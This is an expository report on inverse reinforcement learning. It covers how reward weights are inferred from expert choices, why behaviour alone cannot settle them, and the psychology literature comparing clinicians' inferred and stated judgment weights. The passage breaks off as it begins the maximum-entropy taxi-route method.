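# Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Expert Judgments: Recovering and Checking Implicit Preferences

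## Inferring what an expert values from what the expert chooses

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring what an agent (a person, an animal or a machine) is trying to achieve from a record of what it does. The result is a reward function, a rule that gives each state or action a number, with higher numbers for what the agent finds more desirable. The problem is called inverse because it reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which the programmer supplies the reward and an algorithm searches by trial and error for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. In chess, for example, the programmer sets the reward at 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and the algorithm has to find the moves. In the inverse problem, the algorithm starts with recorded moves and has to infer the reward.

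The reward function is often missing. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of the field, repeats the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg, a task most people can demonstrate but hardly anyone could write a formula to score. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) mentions physicians, whose treatment decisions imply how much risk they accept for a given benefit, which health economists would like to know.

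### States, features and choices

Most work on the problem describes the expert's situation as a Markov decision process, a model of sequential choice with states, actions, transition probabilities (the chance of each next state after each action), a reward, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that gives less weight to later rewards. For example, Harold Zurcher, superintendent of maintenance for the city buses of Madison, Wisconsin, decided every month whether to keep or replace each bus engine. The state was the engine's mileage since its last replacement, the actions were to keep or replace it, and the reward was the negative of the action's cost. A policy is a rule, such as "replace at 200,000 miles", that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. A trajectory is one recorded sequence of states and actions, in this case the log of a single bus.

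Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, used ten years of monthly records on 104 of Zurcher's buses to ask which costs would make his decisions sensible. Zurcher replaced the engines of newer buses about 57,600 miles earlier, on average, than those of the 1975 model, although a replacement on the newer buses cost about a quarter more. Rust concluded that the newer buses' running costs presumably rose faster with mileage. Some of the costs Rust wanted to infer were not in any accounting records, including Zurcher's own sense of how much goodwill a breakdown loses.

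A reward function over many states contains more numbers than a limited record can pin down, so researchers usually assume that it depends on a few features, measurable properties of a state, action or option. The commonest assumption is a weighted sum:

R(s, a) = w · f(s, a) = w₁f₁(s, a) + w₂f₂(s, a) + …

The researcher supplies the features f, and the algorithm infers the weights w. Because the reward is linear, a trajectory's discounted total reward is w · μ, where μ = Σ γᵗ f(sₜ, aₜ) lists each feature's discounted total, called its feature count. With γ = 0.9, a feature that equals 1 on the first two steps and 0 afterwards has a count of 1.9. A policy likewise has expected feature counts, so comparing two policies only requires comparing two short lists of numbers.

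One assumption is still needed, a choice model, which links what the expert values to what the expert does. Under softmax choice, also called Boltzmann rationality, an option's probability is proportional to the exponential of its value:

P(a | s) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ_b exp Q(s, b)

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s: the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. The expert is more likely to choose better actions but may still choose bad ones, and is about equally likely to choose either of two actions with nearly equal values.

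Researchers interpret the randomness in different ways. Rawat and Rust explain that economists attribute it to factors that the chooser sees but the analyst does not, while many machine-learning researchers add a preference for varied behaviour to the agent's objective. Others treat it as error. Kang proves that the economists' model and the varied-behaviour model, suitably normalised, produce identical choice probabilities, so no record of states and actions could distinguish them. An expert who takes the "worse" option a quarter of the time may be careless, or may have noticed something that the researcher's features leave out.

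### Where the idea came from

The softmax formula entered economics well before computer scientists posed the inverse problem. Daniel McFadden, drawing on work in psychology, modelled each option's value as the sum of a part that depends on measurable attributes and a part that varies from chooser to chooser, an approach known as random utility. His *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* was a working paper in 1972 (McFadden (1972)) and was published in 1973. Rust's study of Zurcher extended the method from single choices to sequences of choices, an approach now called dynamic discrete choice, and a footnote in it already mentions solving the "inverse" problem. In computer science, Stuart Russell raised the question in a three-page conference abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998). Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement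 learning* (2021), credit him with seeing at once that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Russell followed with *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which gave two algorithms for an expert whose whole policy is known and one for the more realistic case of a finite set of trajectories. For years the two disciplines worked separately with nearly the same mathematics, economists mainly to forecast the effect of new policies and computer scientists mainly to train machines.

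### An example with two features

Imagine an editor who repeatedly chooses between two manuscripts. Each has a score for clarity and a score for originality, and the editor's value for it is w₁ × clarity + w₂ × originality. With only two options, softmax choice reduces to

P(choose the first) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w · d)),

where d is the first manuscript's features minus the second's. Solved for the weights, this reads w · d = ln(P / (1 − P)).

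In one batch of pairs, the first manuscript is a point clearer than the second and equally original, so d = (1, 0). The editor picks it 73% of the time. Since ln(0.73 / 0.27) ≈ 0.99, the weight on clarity is about 1. In another batch, the first manuscript is a point clearer but a point less original, so d = (1, −1), and the editor picks each manuscript half the time. The log-odds are ln(1) = 0, so w₁ − w₂ = 0 and originality also has a weight of about 1. Given these weights, in pairs the editor has not yet seen, a manuscript that is a point better on both counts should win 88% of the time.

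The estimates are more precise when they are based on more choices. If the 73% comes from 100 choices, a conventional 95% interval for the clarity weight runs from roughly 0.55 to 1.44. For seven choices out of ten, the interval runs from about −0.5 to 2.2, which is too wide to show whether the editor likes clarity at all.

More answers do not always help determine the individual weights. Suppose every manuscript that is a point clearer is also a point more original, so that all the differences are multiples of (1, 1). If the editor prefers the manuscript that is one point better on both 88% of the time, this shows only that w₁ + w₂ ≈ 2. Weights of (1, 1), (2, 0) and (3, −1) fit equally well, even though (3, −1) means that the editor dislikes originality. Another thousand such pairs would make the estimate of the sum more precise but would not show how to divide it between the two weights.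 Rust had this problem in Madison. Ordinary running costs and the expected cost of breakdowns both depend on mileage, and without separate data on either he could estimate only a combined cost.

An editor's weights are harder to infer if the editor never errs, because perfectly consistent choices give only inequalities, while the frequencies of a fallible editor's choices gave equations. If the editor always picks the clearer of two equally original manuscripts, we can infer that w₁ is positive but not how large it is. If the editor always prefers one point of clarity to one point of originality, but always prefers two points of originality to one of clarity, then w₁ is between w₂ and 2w₂. Weights of (1.5, 1), (1.9, 1) and (150, 100) all satisfy this.

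The same holds for sequences of choices. A university lecture, Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, writes out Ng and Russell's condition for a reward that depends only on the state. If the expert takes action a₁ in state s, then for every alternative a

Σ P(s′ | s, a₁) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

where V(s′) is the value of arriving in s′ and then following the expert's policy. In words, the chosen action must lead to prospects at least as good as any other action would. Usually a great many rewards satisfy the whole set of inequalities, a problem that Ng and Russell called degeneracy. They proposed to take the reward under which the observed policy beats its rivals most clearly, which makes the calculation a linear program and easy to solve. It is a rule for breaking ties, however, and no evidence that the expert holds that particular reward. Later methods break the tie differently,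 by maximum entropy for instance, or keep many candidate rewards with a probability for each, as Bayesian inference does.

### What behaviour cannot settle

Scarce data and badly chosen pairs are practical troubles. Other ambiguities would survive an unlimited record of behaviour in every state.

The crudest solution is a reward of zero everywhere, which lecture slides by Ge, *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list as always available. If the analyst assumes that the expert never errs, zero or any other constant reward explains any behaviour, because it makes every policy equally good. Assuming softmax choice instead rules out constant rewards, since an indifferent expert would then choose uniformly at random. But Rawat and Rust point out that under softmax choice one can always set the reward of an action equal to the logarithm of the probability with which the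 expert takes it. This reward fits the behaviour perfectly but only restates how often the expert takes each action, so a perfect fit does not prove that the analyst has found what the expert values.

Choices alone also can't separate the scale of an expert's weights from the expert's consistency. Softmax choice often includes a parameter β that multiplies all values, with a high β for a consistent chooser and a low one for an erratic chooser. Only the product of β and the weights affects the choices, so the editor's 73% fits a clarity weight of 1 with β = 1, or a weight of ½ with β = 2. This ambiguity does little harm if one wants only the relative weights. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a wrong β leaves the ranking of policies intact, and that softmax inference has this guarantee for no other mistake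 about the choice model. But one can't compare the strength of two experts' preferences without knowing how consistent each of them is. The problem is much worse when an expert's whole way of choosing is unknown.

Adding the same constant to every reward likewise changes nothing in a process without end, because every option gains equally. It is the simplest instance of a much larger family of changes, potential-based shaping. Assign any number Φ(s), a "potential", to each state, and replace the reward by

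R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s),

where E[Φ(s′)] is the average potential of the next state. Along any path the added terms cancel in sequence, and what remains is −Φ of the starting state, which no choice can alter. Every action in a given state thus shifts in value by the same amount, and the expert's choice probabilities stay as they were.

Consider a walker with two states, valley and summit, who can stay or move at each step, with γ = 0.9. Let the original reward be 1 for each step spent staying on the summit and 0 for everything else. Now give the valley a potential of 0 and the summit a potential of −10:

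| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the valley | 0 | 0 |
| Climb to the summit | 0 | −9 |
| Stay on the summit | 1 | 2 |
| Descend to the valley | 0 | 10 |

The original column describes someone who likes being on the summit, while the shaped column seems to describe someone who hates the climb and loves the way down. Yet under both, assuming the best choices at later steps, climbing is worth 0.9 more than staying in the valley, and staying on the summit is worth 1.9 more than leaving it. A softmax walker with either reward climbs 71% of the time and stays on the summit 87% of the time, so no amount of observation under these conditions could tell the two rewards apart.

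Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) that shaping of this kind, like multiplication by a positive number, leaves the best policy unchanged, and that any other change may alter it unless more is known about the environment. The ambiguity is smaller for softmax choice than for a perfect expert. Skalse and Abate show that, under softmax choice, two rewards produce the same behaviour if and only if they differ by shaping and by redistributing reward among an action's possible outcomes without changing the average. (A bet that pays 1 on heads and nothing on tails is equivalent to a sure ½.) A perfect expert reveals which policy is best but, outside trivial cases, not how the others compare. The reward is also undetermined in states that the expert never reaches. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result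 to continuous states and actions, where shaping and unvisited states still leave the reward ambiguous.

Under softmax choice, the ambiguity doesn't matter while the conditions stay the same, because all the candidate rewards rank the policies alike. With a perfect expert, the observed policy is best under every candidate, though the candidates may rank the other policies differently. The ambiguity matters most when the conditions change. If the walker's discount factor drops to 0.5, so that the future counts for less, the best plan under the original reward is still to climb and stay, but under the shaped reward it is now to leave the summit at once and remain in the valley. With a larger potential, a smaller change is enough. If the potential on the summit is −1,000, lowering the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.898 reverses the plan. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that for any change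 in the transition probabilities, and for nearly any change in the discount factor, some reward that fits the old behaviour perfectly is as wrong as their measure allows in the new setting.

The expert's behaviour alone cannot determine which reward is right, so economists commonly assume that the reward of one action in each state is known. If staying in the valley and descending are both assigned a reward of 0, only the original column of the table remains possible. Kang correctly describes this as a normalisation that excludes no pattern of behaviour. But Rawat and Rust call the same assumption "far from innocuous", and their point matters more to anyone who wants to know the expert's values, because assigning descending a reward of 10 instead gives the shaped column, which fits the behaviour just as perfectly. Observing the expert in a second environment, when possible, provides better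 evidence. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that behaviour in two environments with sufficiently different transition probabilities determines the reward up to a constant.

In most applications, the list of features breaks the tie. If "staying on the summit" is the only feature, no weight on it can produce the shaped column, so the ambiguity disappears, but only because the researcher assumed it away. A wrong or incomplete list will also give definite weights.

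### Why infer a reward at all

Given these difficulties, one might prefer to copy the expert directly. Imitation learning does this by fitting a policy to the recorded states and actions, without inferring what the expert wants. That may be enough when the goal is only to reproduce good behaviour in familiar conditions. Skalse and Abate grant that a reward inferred for this purpose need not match the expert's real intentions.

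The usual argument for inferring a reward is that it carries over to situations in which there is nothing to copy. McFadden tested this in the 1970s on BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's rail system. His team surveyed travellers before the system opened, when there were no passengers to imitate, and fitted a choice model. They forecast that BART would carry 6.3% of trips to work, while the official forecast was about 15%. In 1975 it carried 6.2%. But a forecast can be accurate overall while some of the weights behind it are off. McFadden later wrote in ACCESS Magazine that "to some extent, we were right for the wrong reasons", because the team had overestimated both people's willingness to walk to a station and their use of buses once BART was there.

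Rawat and Rust describe a similar comparison by Justin Fu and colleagues, who used a simulated four-legged robot. When the experimenters disabled two of the legs, a policy trained to imitate failed completely, but a reward learned by a method designed to separate out the shaping term allowed the robot to develop a new crawling gait. The method's guarantee holds only if the environment has no randomness and the reward depends only on the state.

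A reward can also explain behaviour. Ng and Russell thought it was often a much more compact description of behaviour than the policy, and we learn more about the editor from two weights than from a list of a thousand verdicts. Economists want rewards because a model of behaviour alone predicts what people will do under a new tax, but not whether they will be better off. The shaping ambiguity is a serious problem for these uses, because the valley-and-summit table gives two incompatible explanations of the same walker.

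Finally, a program that infers what an expert values might choose better than the expert. The editor picks the less clear of two equally original manuscripts 27% of the time, and a program that imitates the editor will do the same. A program that acts on the inferred weights will always pick the clearer one. That is an improvement if the editor picked the less clear manuscripts by mistake. If the editor was responding to some merit that neither score records, the program loses good judgement by keeping only the part that was easy to measure.

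### Ways to check inferred weights

The easiest way to check inferred weights is held-out agreement, which measures how often they predict choices that the researcher did not use to fit them, though a table of the expert's habits can also score well on this. Researchers can also compare the weights with stated weights, the importance that the expert says each feature has, or ask experts to rate people or behaviour and see whether the learned reward ranks them in the same order. If the experimenter built the agent, the true reward is known, so researchers can compute regret, which is how much true reward is lost by acting on the learned reward. The hardest check is to change the environment, as with BART, because rewards that agreed on all the old behaviour can make different predictions in the new environment.

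## Clinical judges: inferred weights compared with stated weights

In 1923 Henry Wallace, later Vice-President of the United States, suggested using linear models to analyse "what is on the corn judge's mind". Psychologists took up the idea in the 1950s, mostly to study clinicians. They also asked the experts how much each feature mattered, which produced the oldest body of evidence on whether inferred weights match the weights experts state.

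### How policy capturing works

Psychologists call the method policy capturing, or judgment analysis. It has five steps:

1. The researcher picks a few cues, which are features under another name, and assembles a set of cases, each with a value for every cue. The cases may be real patients' test scores or invented patients.
2. The expert sees only those values and rates every case, for instance on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic.
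3. A linear regression finds the weights b₁, b₂, … for which b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … comes closest to the expert's ratings, meaning that the sum of the squared errors is as small as possible. Researchers usually put all the cues on a common scale first, so that they can compare the weights.
4. The researcher applies the weights to new cases and correlates the predictions with the expert's ratings of them, which gives the held-out agreement.
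5. The expert often rates some cases a second time, days later, which shows how consistent the ratings are.

The psychologist Kenneth Hammond was the first to analyse clinical judgment in this way, according to *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018). Ten clinicians estimated the intelligence of 78 patients from their responses to the Rorschach inkblot test. Hammond fitted a regression to each clinician's estimates for 39 of the patients and used it to predict the estimates for the other 39. The median correlation between predictions and estimates was 0.85.

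Inferring a clinical judge's weights from ratings is the one-step version of the inverse problem. Each case is judged separately, so there are no transition probabilities, discount factor or later rewards. The shaping ambiguity cannot arise either, because it depends on a next state. A rating also contains more information than a choice, because it shows how much higher the expert places one case than another. If inferred weights are hard to interpret even here, they will be no easier to interpret when they are inferred from sequences of actions.

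However, most of these judgments are diagnoses or forecasts. A weight in a model of a diagnosis describes what the clinician treats as evidence of illness, not what the clinician wants. Treatment decisions are closer to the subject of this report because they depend on both beliefs about the patient and preferences about outcomes, but a regression combines the two in the same weight.

### Prediction without description

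Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, gave the method's best-known caveat, that a model can reproduce a judge's ratings without showing how the judge reached them. He called such models paramorphic, borrowing a term from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite are paramorphs because they have the same chemical formula but different crystal structures, so the formula alone doesn't show the structure. Similarly, if a judge's ratings fit X + Y almost perfectly, they fit √(X² + Y² + 2XY) exactly as well for positive scores, because the two expressions are equal. The fit therefore cannot show which calculation the judge performs, if either.

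Hoffman illustrated the method with two judges who rated the intelligence of 100 people from nine pieces of information, then rated them again several days later. Judge 15's two sets of ratings correlated at 0.876 and Judge 18's at 0.836. On new cases, the linear models correlated with the ratings at 0.937 for Judge 15 and 0.837 for Judge 18. Judge 15's model therefore predicted the judge's ratings better than the judge's own second set did. After a correction for the judges' inconsistency, the linear model explained almost all the variance in Judge 15's ratings but left about 18% of the variance in Judge 18's unexplained.

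Hoffman then asked each judge to divide 100 points among the nine pieces of information according to their importance. To compare the points with the regression, he converted the regression weights into shares that add up to 1:

share of cue i = βᵢrᵢ / R²

Here βᵢ is the cue's regression weight, rᵢ is the cue's correlation with the judgments, and R is the correlation between the model's predictions and the judgments. Judge 18's points agreed closely with these shares. Judge 15's points differed more, especially for three of the nine cues, even though the linear model predicted Judge 15's judgments almost perfectly.

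Hoffman converted regression weights into shares because the weights can mislead when cues are correlated. In an example he took from a statistics textbook, two cues correlate with each other at 0.707. The first correlates with the judgments at 0.4 and the second at 0. The regression weights are 0.8 and −0.566, and Hoffman notes that these correlations would give the second cue a weight of −0.566 even if the judge had never seen it. His shares are 1 and 0, which looks more sensible. But a judge who does subtract the second cue in this proportion would produce the same correlations, and the cue would still get a share of 0. Hoffman's method therefore settles on one of the two explanations by convention, much as economists fix the reward of one action.

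Hoffman also described a counselling psychologist who rated people's sociability from eight personality scores and claimed to look for patterns. The psychologist said that some scores counted only in pairs, and only when both were extreme. Hoffman built a model with these interactions, and its predictions correlated with the psychologist's ratings at 0.88, compared with 0.91 for a plain weighted sum. The psychologist had also given both interactions more weight than they had in the fitted model. Hoffman suspected that people like to believe their thinking is more complex than it is, though he called it reckless to generalise from one person. His argument about paramorphic models is another reason for caution, because a weighted sum can also imitate a judge who does use patterns.

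### The clinician against the model of the clinician

A regression that keeps an expert's weights but removes the expert's inconsistency might judge better than the expert. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested this on a task that Paul Meehl had chosen because clinicians believed it required recognizing patterns. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists used the profiles of 861 psychiatric patients on the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a questionnaire that gives 11 scores, to rate each patient from least to most psychotic. Goldberg fitted a separate regression to each clinician's ratings without using the patients' diagnoses. All the patients already had a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis, so he could compare both the clinicians and their models with the diagnoses.

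The typical clinician's ratings correlated with the true diagnoses at 0.28, and the typical model's at 0.31. Of the 29 models, 25 did better than the clinicians they modeled. When Goldberg fitted the models to a tenth of the cases and compared them with the clinicians on the rest, the models still did better in 72% of the comparisons.

An equation from Hammond's group shows where the advantage came from. A judge's accuracy is

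accuracy = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

Rₑ measures how well a weighted sum of the cues can predict the diagnosis, and Rₛ measures how well a weighted sum can predict the judge's ratings. G is the correlation between the predictions of the two sums. C is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained, so it measures any valid insight that the judge's linear model misses. The model's accuracy is G·Rₑ, since a formula is perfectly consistent. Goldberg's averages were G = 0.68, Rₑ = 0.46, Rₛ = 0.77 and C = 0.08, so the model's accuracy is 0.68 × 0.46 ≈ 0.31. For the judge, the first term falls to 0.24 because Rₛ is below 1, and the second term adds back only about 0.05.

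The positive value of C means that the regression discarded some good judgment along with the error. Goldberg found more evidence of this when he averaged the 29 clinicians' ratings for each patient. Averaging removes most individual inconsistency without a model, and it raised the accuracy to 0.35. A regression fitted to these averages did slightly worse, at 0.33, because it removed some good judgment and there was little random error left to remove.

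### Equal weights and random weights

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, pointed out that Goldberg's result shows the regression extracted each clinician's expertise only if the inferred weights do better than weights from another source. Dawes and Bernard Corrigan therefore built 10,000 models for each of five tasks. They chose the weights at random but set the signs so that each cue counted in the sensible direction. They also tried giving all cues the same weight. The table shows average correlations with the true outcome.

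| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Best possible weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Students' grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
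| Values of ellipses in a laboratory task | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Equal weights beat the models of the judges in all five tasks, and the random models did about as well as the models of the judges or better in all but the last. Dawes concluded that the experts contributed by knowing which variables to look at and in which direction each one counts. Their inferred weights did not help predict the outcome.

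The last row also shows that a model can fit well even when its form is wrong. The experimenters calculated each ellipse's value by multiplying its size, eccentricity and greyness in pairs and adding the three products. No cue had a fixed weight in this rule, because the effect of each depended on the others. Yet a plain sum of the three cues correlated with the true values at 0.97.

Dawes explains these results by what he calls a flat maximum: moving the weights away from their best values hardly changes the predictions, as long as the signs stay right. Suppose two cues, X and Y, are uncorrelated and on a common scale, and one judge uses 2X + Y while another uses X + 2Y. The judges disagree about which cue matters more, yet their judgments correlate at 0.80. That correlation rises to 0.93 if the cues correlate at 0.5, and to 0.99 if the cues correlate at 0.9. Real cues are often correlated,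 as test scores and school grades are. A researcher who attributes one judge's weights to the other may therefore still see almost perfect agreement on new cases.

Good prediction is therefore weak evidence about the weights, but it is still evidence. Dawes's table can make it seem weaker than it is because the table concerns predictions of outcomes, and equal weights are often much less accurate than regression weights at predicting a judge's decisions. Harries (1995), in *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management*, a thesis on British general practitioners, collected figures from several studies. In a 1986 study by John Kirwan and others, 89 doctors assessed cases of rheumatoid arthritis. Regressions explained 73% of the variance in their judgments on average, and equal weights only 41%. Overfitting could explain some of the gap, since a regression with ten cues and 50 cases would on average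 explain about 20% of the variance even in random judgments. The rest is probably because doctors ignore many of the available cues. Harries's own general practitioners responded measurably to only about four of the 12 or 13 cues they were given. Policy capturing can distinguish a cue that matters a great deal from one that hardly matters, but it can't reliably distinguish a weight of 0.3 from a weight of 0.4 when the cues are correlated and there are few cases. Dawes recommends at least 15 to 20 cases per cue before trusting regression weights to do better than equal ones on new cases.

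How the researcher measures the cues can also reverse a result. Dawes knew of only one published case in which the judges beat their models. Forty-three bank loan officers had used five financial ratios to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74% of the time and their models 72%, and 77% of the officers did better than their own models. Goldberg noticed that many of the ratios had very lopsided distributions, so he rescaled them and fitted the models again to the same answers. After that, 72% of the models did better than the officers.

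### Do experts know their own weights?

Much of the literature treats inferred weights as a reliable record of what matters to an expert, and so reads a disagreement with the expert's own account as a lack of self-knowledge. For example, *Clinical Judgment Analysis* (Kirwan, Chaput de Saintonge and Joyce, 1990) presents computed models as revealing how much importance doctors attach to each item of information.

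*Comparison of Bayesian and regression approaches to the study of information processing* (Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1971) reviewed early studies that compared stated with inferred weights. As Harries summarises the findings, judges overrate minor cues and underrate the few major ones, and they generally report using more cues than the regression detects. In one study from 1970, 98% of participants reported using all four available cues, but only 26% measurably did so. Stated weights also predict judgments less well than inferred ones, even on new cases, where overfitting cannot help the regression. Among the 89 doctors who assessed arthritis, stated weights explained 39% of the variance, and for 49 of the doctors they did worse than equal weights.

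*Behavioral Decision Theory* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1977) describes six experiments from about the same time that led Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson to conclude that people are unaware of what influences their judgments. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people, when asked to explain a judgment, rely on general theories about what would plausibly influence anyone. Harries found some support for this among doctors. Their stated policies resembled one another more than their inferred policies did, as one would expect if the doctors were partly reciting a shared idea of good practice.

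But dividing 100 points among the cues tests more than self-knowledge, because the judge also has to remember what influenced the judgments over dozens of cases and express it in the same units as a regression weight. People are bad at the last step even when their own behaviour is not involved. Harries cites evidence that they do not notice correlations of 0.2 or 0.4 in unfamiliar data, and describe correlations of 0.6 and 0.8 as small. A judge could therefore know which cues matter and still spread the points too evenly.

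Barbara Reilly and Michael Doherty tested whether people could recognise their own judgment policies without having to express them as numbers. In a study from 1989 and in Reilly and Doherty (1992), *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, students judged jobs or possible room-mates, then tried to pick out their own policy from an array of policies inferred from all the participants. Harries reports that they succeeded far more often than chance would predict, even though the stated weights in the 1989 study had correlated with the inferred ones at only 0.2 on average. In the 1992 study, the average correlation reached about 0.73 in the best condition. People may recognise a policy that they couldn't have written down, because dividing points requires them to recall the policy and translate it into numbers.

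Harries repeated the recognition test with 32 British general practitioners, in an experiment also reported in *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*. The doctors had earlier rated how likely they were to prescribe certain drugs to hypothetical patients, and had stated how important each cue was to them. About ten months later, each doctor looked at bar charts of twelve doctors' policies and chose the three most likely to be his or her own, so guessing would succeed one time in four. Of 30 doctors, 17 recognized their inferred policy for cholesterol-lowering drugs, and 12 of 30 did so for drugs to prevent migraine. Both results are better than chance. Surprisingly, the doctors did no better with the policies they had stated themselves, which 18 recognized for cholesterol-lowering drugs and 12 for migraine drugs.

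The results of the recognition test are also hard to interpret. To find their own chart, doctors must know what distinguishes them from the other eleven, so success depends on how different the others are. A doctor who believes that age and cholesterol matter most would pick the chart closest to that belief, which may well be the right one even if the belief is only roughly true. Harries found that doctors who recognised their inferred policy had stated their weights hardly more accurately than those who had not. For the cholesterol drugs, the average correlations between stated and inferred weights were 0.68 and 0.63, an insignificant difference. Recognition far above chance therefore shows that people know something about their policies, but not that they know the weights.

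Stated weights might also accurately describe which cues doctors attend to. In a further experiment, Harries hid the patients' details until the doctors asked for them. The importance the doctors had assigned to each cue matched how often they looked at it more closely than it matched how much the cue changed their decisions. A doctor who always checks blood pressure has some reason to call it important, even if it rarely changes the prescription. Reilly and Doherty had made a similar suggestion about attention.

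Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, describes self-insight research as a comparison of two attempts to recover a judge's model, one by statistical analysis of the judge's behaviour and one from the judge's own description. Both can fail. For example, a doctor who looks at a second symptom only when the first is present has no fixed set of weights, so both a regression and any division of 100 points among the symptoms will misdescribe the doctor's policy. Letting experts state rules instead of weights has not settled how well they know their own policies. Harries found that models built from such rules generally predicted judgments less well than a regression did, but this would be expected either if the experts were wrong about themselves or if weighted sums can closely reproduce the judgments of almost any policy.

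Smoking could push the decisions of Harries's doctors in opposite directions. It raises the risk of heart disease, and the doctors prescribed cholesterol-lowering drugs only to patients they considered at high risk, but some refused the drugs to smokers to persuade them to quit. An inferred weight near zero might therefore belong to a doctor who doesn't care about smoking or to one whose two motives cancel out. Only the doctors' explanations distinguish these cases. Stated weights are a poor check on the exact size of an inferred weight, but an expert's account of the reasons can reveal that a feature combines several motives or that a feature is missing.

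### Who should get the kidney

Researchers have recently returned to these questions because they want algorithms to follow people's moral judgments, often using the allocation of donor kidneys as their example. Most respondents in these studies have been lay people rather than transplant doctors, and respondents usually choose between two patients instead of rating one at a time.

Freedman and colleagues, in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), first asked people which characteristics of a patient an allocation system may take into account. They then described imaginary patients by age, drinking habits and general health, and asked other respondents to choose who should receive a kidney. From these choices they estimated a score for every type of patient with the Bradley–Terry model, in which

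P(choose patient i over patient j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ).

This is softmax choice between two options, with each score s equal to the exponential of the patient's value. In simulations of a kidney exchange, a scheme that matches donors with patients, using the scores changed which patients received kidneys, but the exact numbers made little difference as long as the ranking of the patients stayed the same. Because of this flat maximum, people who run such an exchange don't need precise scores, but it is also hard to tell from the results whether the scores were right.

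Pooling many people's answers creates a further ambiguity. If 70% of the answers favour the younger of two patients, all respondents may share a mild preference for that patient and waver when they answer, or 70% may firmly favour the younger patient and 30% the older. The Bradley–Terry scores are identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires asking the same person more than once.

In *On the Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler and colleagues put the same kidney dilemmas to the same people in ten sessions over two weeks, changing only the order. In controversial cases, participants changed their answers about 10% to 18% of the time on average, with large differences between individuals. This inconsistency limits how accurately any model can predict a person's answers. If someone picks the same patient in nine sessions out of ten, a model that always gives one answer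 can agree with that person at most 90% of the time, and a higher score on a small test would be luck.

Participants reversed their answers more often when they found the decision difficult and took longer over it, as softmax choice predicts when the patients' values are close. On that reading, the reversals help to measure the weights, since a nine-to-one split means a difference in value of ln 9 ≈ 2.2. But people may also reverse an answer because they have changed their minds, and then there is no single set of weights to find. This matters here because most of the respondents were not experts. Harries remarks that policy capturing normally relies on experienced judges because novices have no policy to capture, and someone who first thinks about kidney allocation during a survey may be forming a view while the researcher is trying to measure it. Experience does not fully solve the problem,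 since a formula's prediction can match an experienced clinician's judgment better than the clinician's own second judgment of the same case does.

Keswani and colleagues found another difficulty when they asked twenty people to explain their kidney decisions in interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025). The participants differed in how much they valued each characteristic and in how they reached a decision. Many described shortcuts that simplified complicated comparisons. Some changed their opinions, and some lacked confidence because they wanted to know more about the patients.

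Some simple shortcuts cannot be expressed as a weighted sum. Imagine a respondent who chooses the younger patient if the ages differ by more than ten years, and otherwise the one who drinks less. Patient A is 30 and has five drinks a day, B is 38 and has three, and C is 46 and has one. The respondent prefers B to A and C to B, because the ages in each pair are within ten years and the preferred patient drinks less. But A is 16 years younger than C, so the respondent prefers A to C. No scores can put B above A, C above B and A above C. A regression on this respondent's choices would still produce weights for age and drinking, and it would predict most of the choices correctly if the sample contained mostly young and old patients, or mostly patients of similar age.

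## Taxi drivers and route planning: maximum-entropy inference

Unlike a clinician's ratings of separate patients, a taxi driver's turns affect one another. Each turn determines which streets come next, and a driver may put up with a slow street to reach a fast road. An algorithm that infers what drivers value therefore has to compare whole routes. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) did this for taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. By 2022, when Gleave and Toyer published *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a refined version of the method had become the most popular form of inverse reinforcement learning.

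In the taxi model, the states are road segments, the actions are turns, and a trip ends when the driver reaches the destination. The rewards along the way are all negative, so it is easier to call them costs. Later costs count as much as earlier ones, so a route's feature counts are plain totals, such as the miles of interstate or the number of left turns. Only the destination differs between trips, so all of them help to estimate the same weights.

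### From feature counts to a probability for every route

The method starts from one requirement: the model's routes must have, on average, the same feature counts as the drivers' routes. If f(τ) is the list of feature counts of a route τ, and f̃ is the drivers' average, then the model's probabilities must satisfy

Σ P(τ) f(τ) = f̃.

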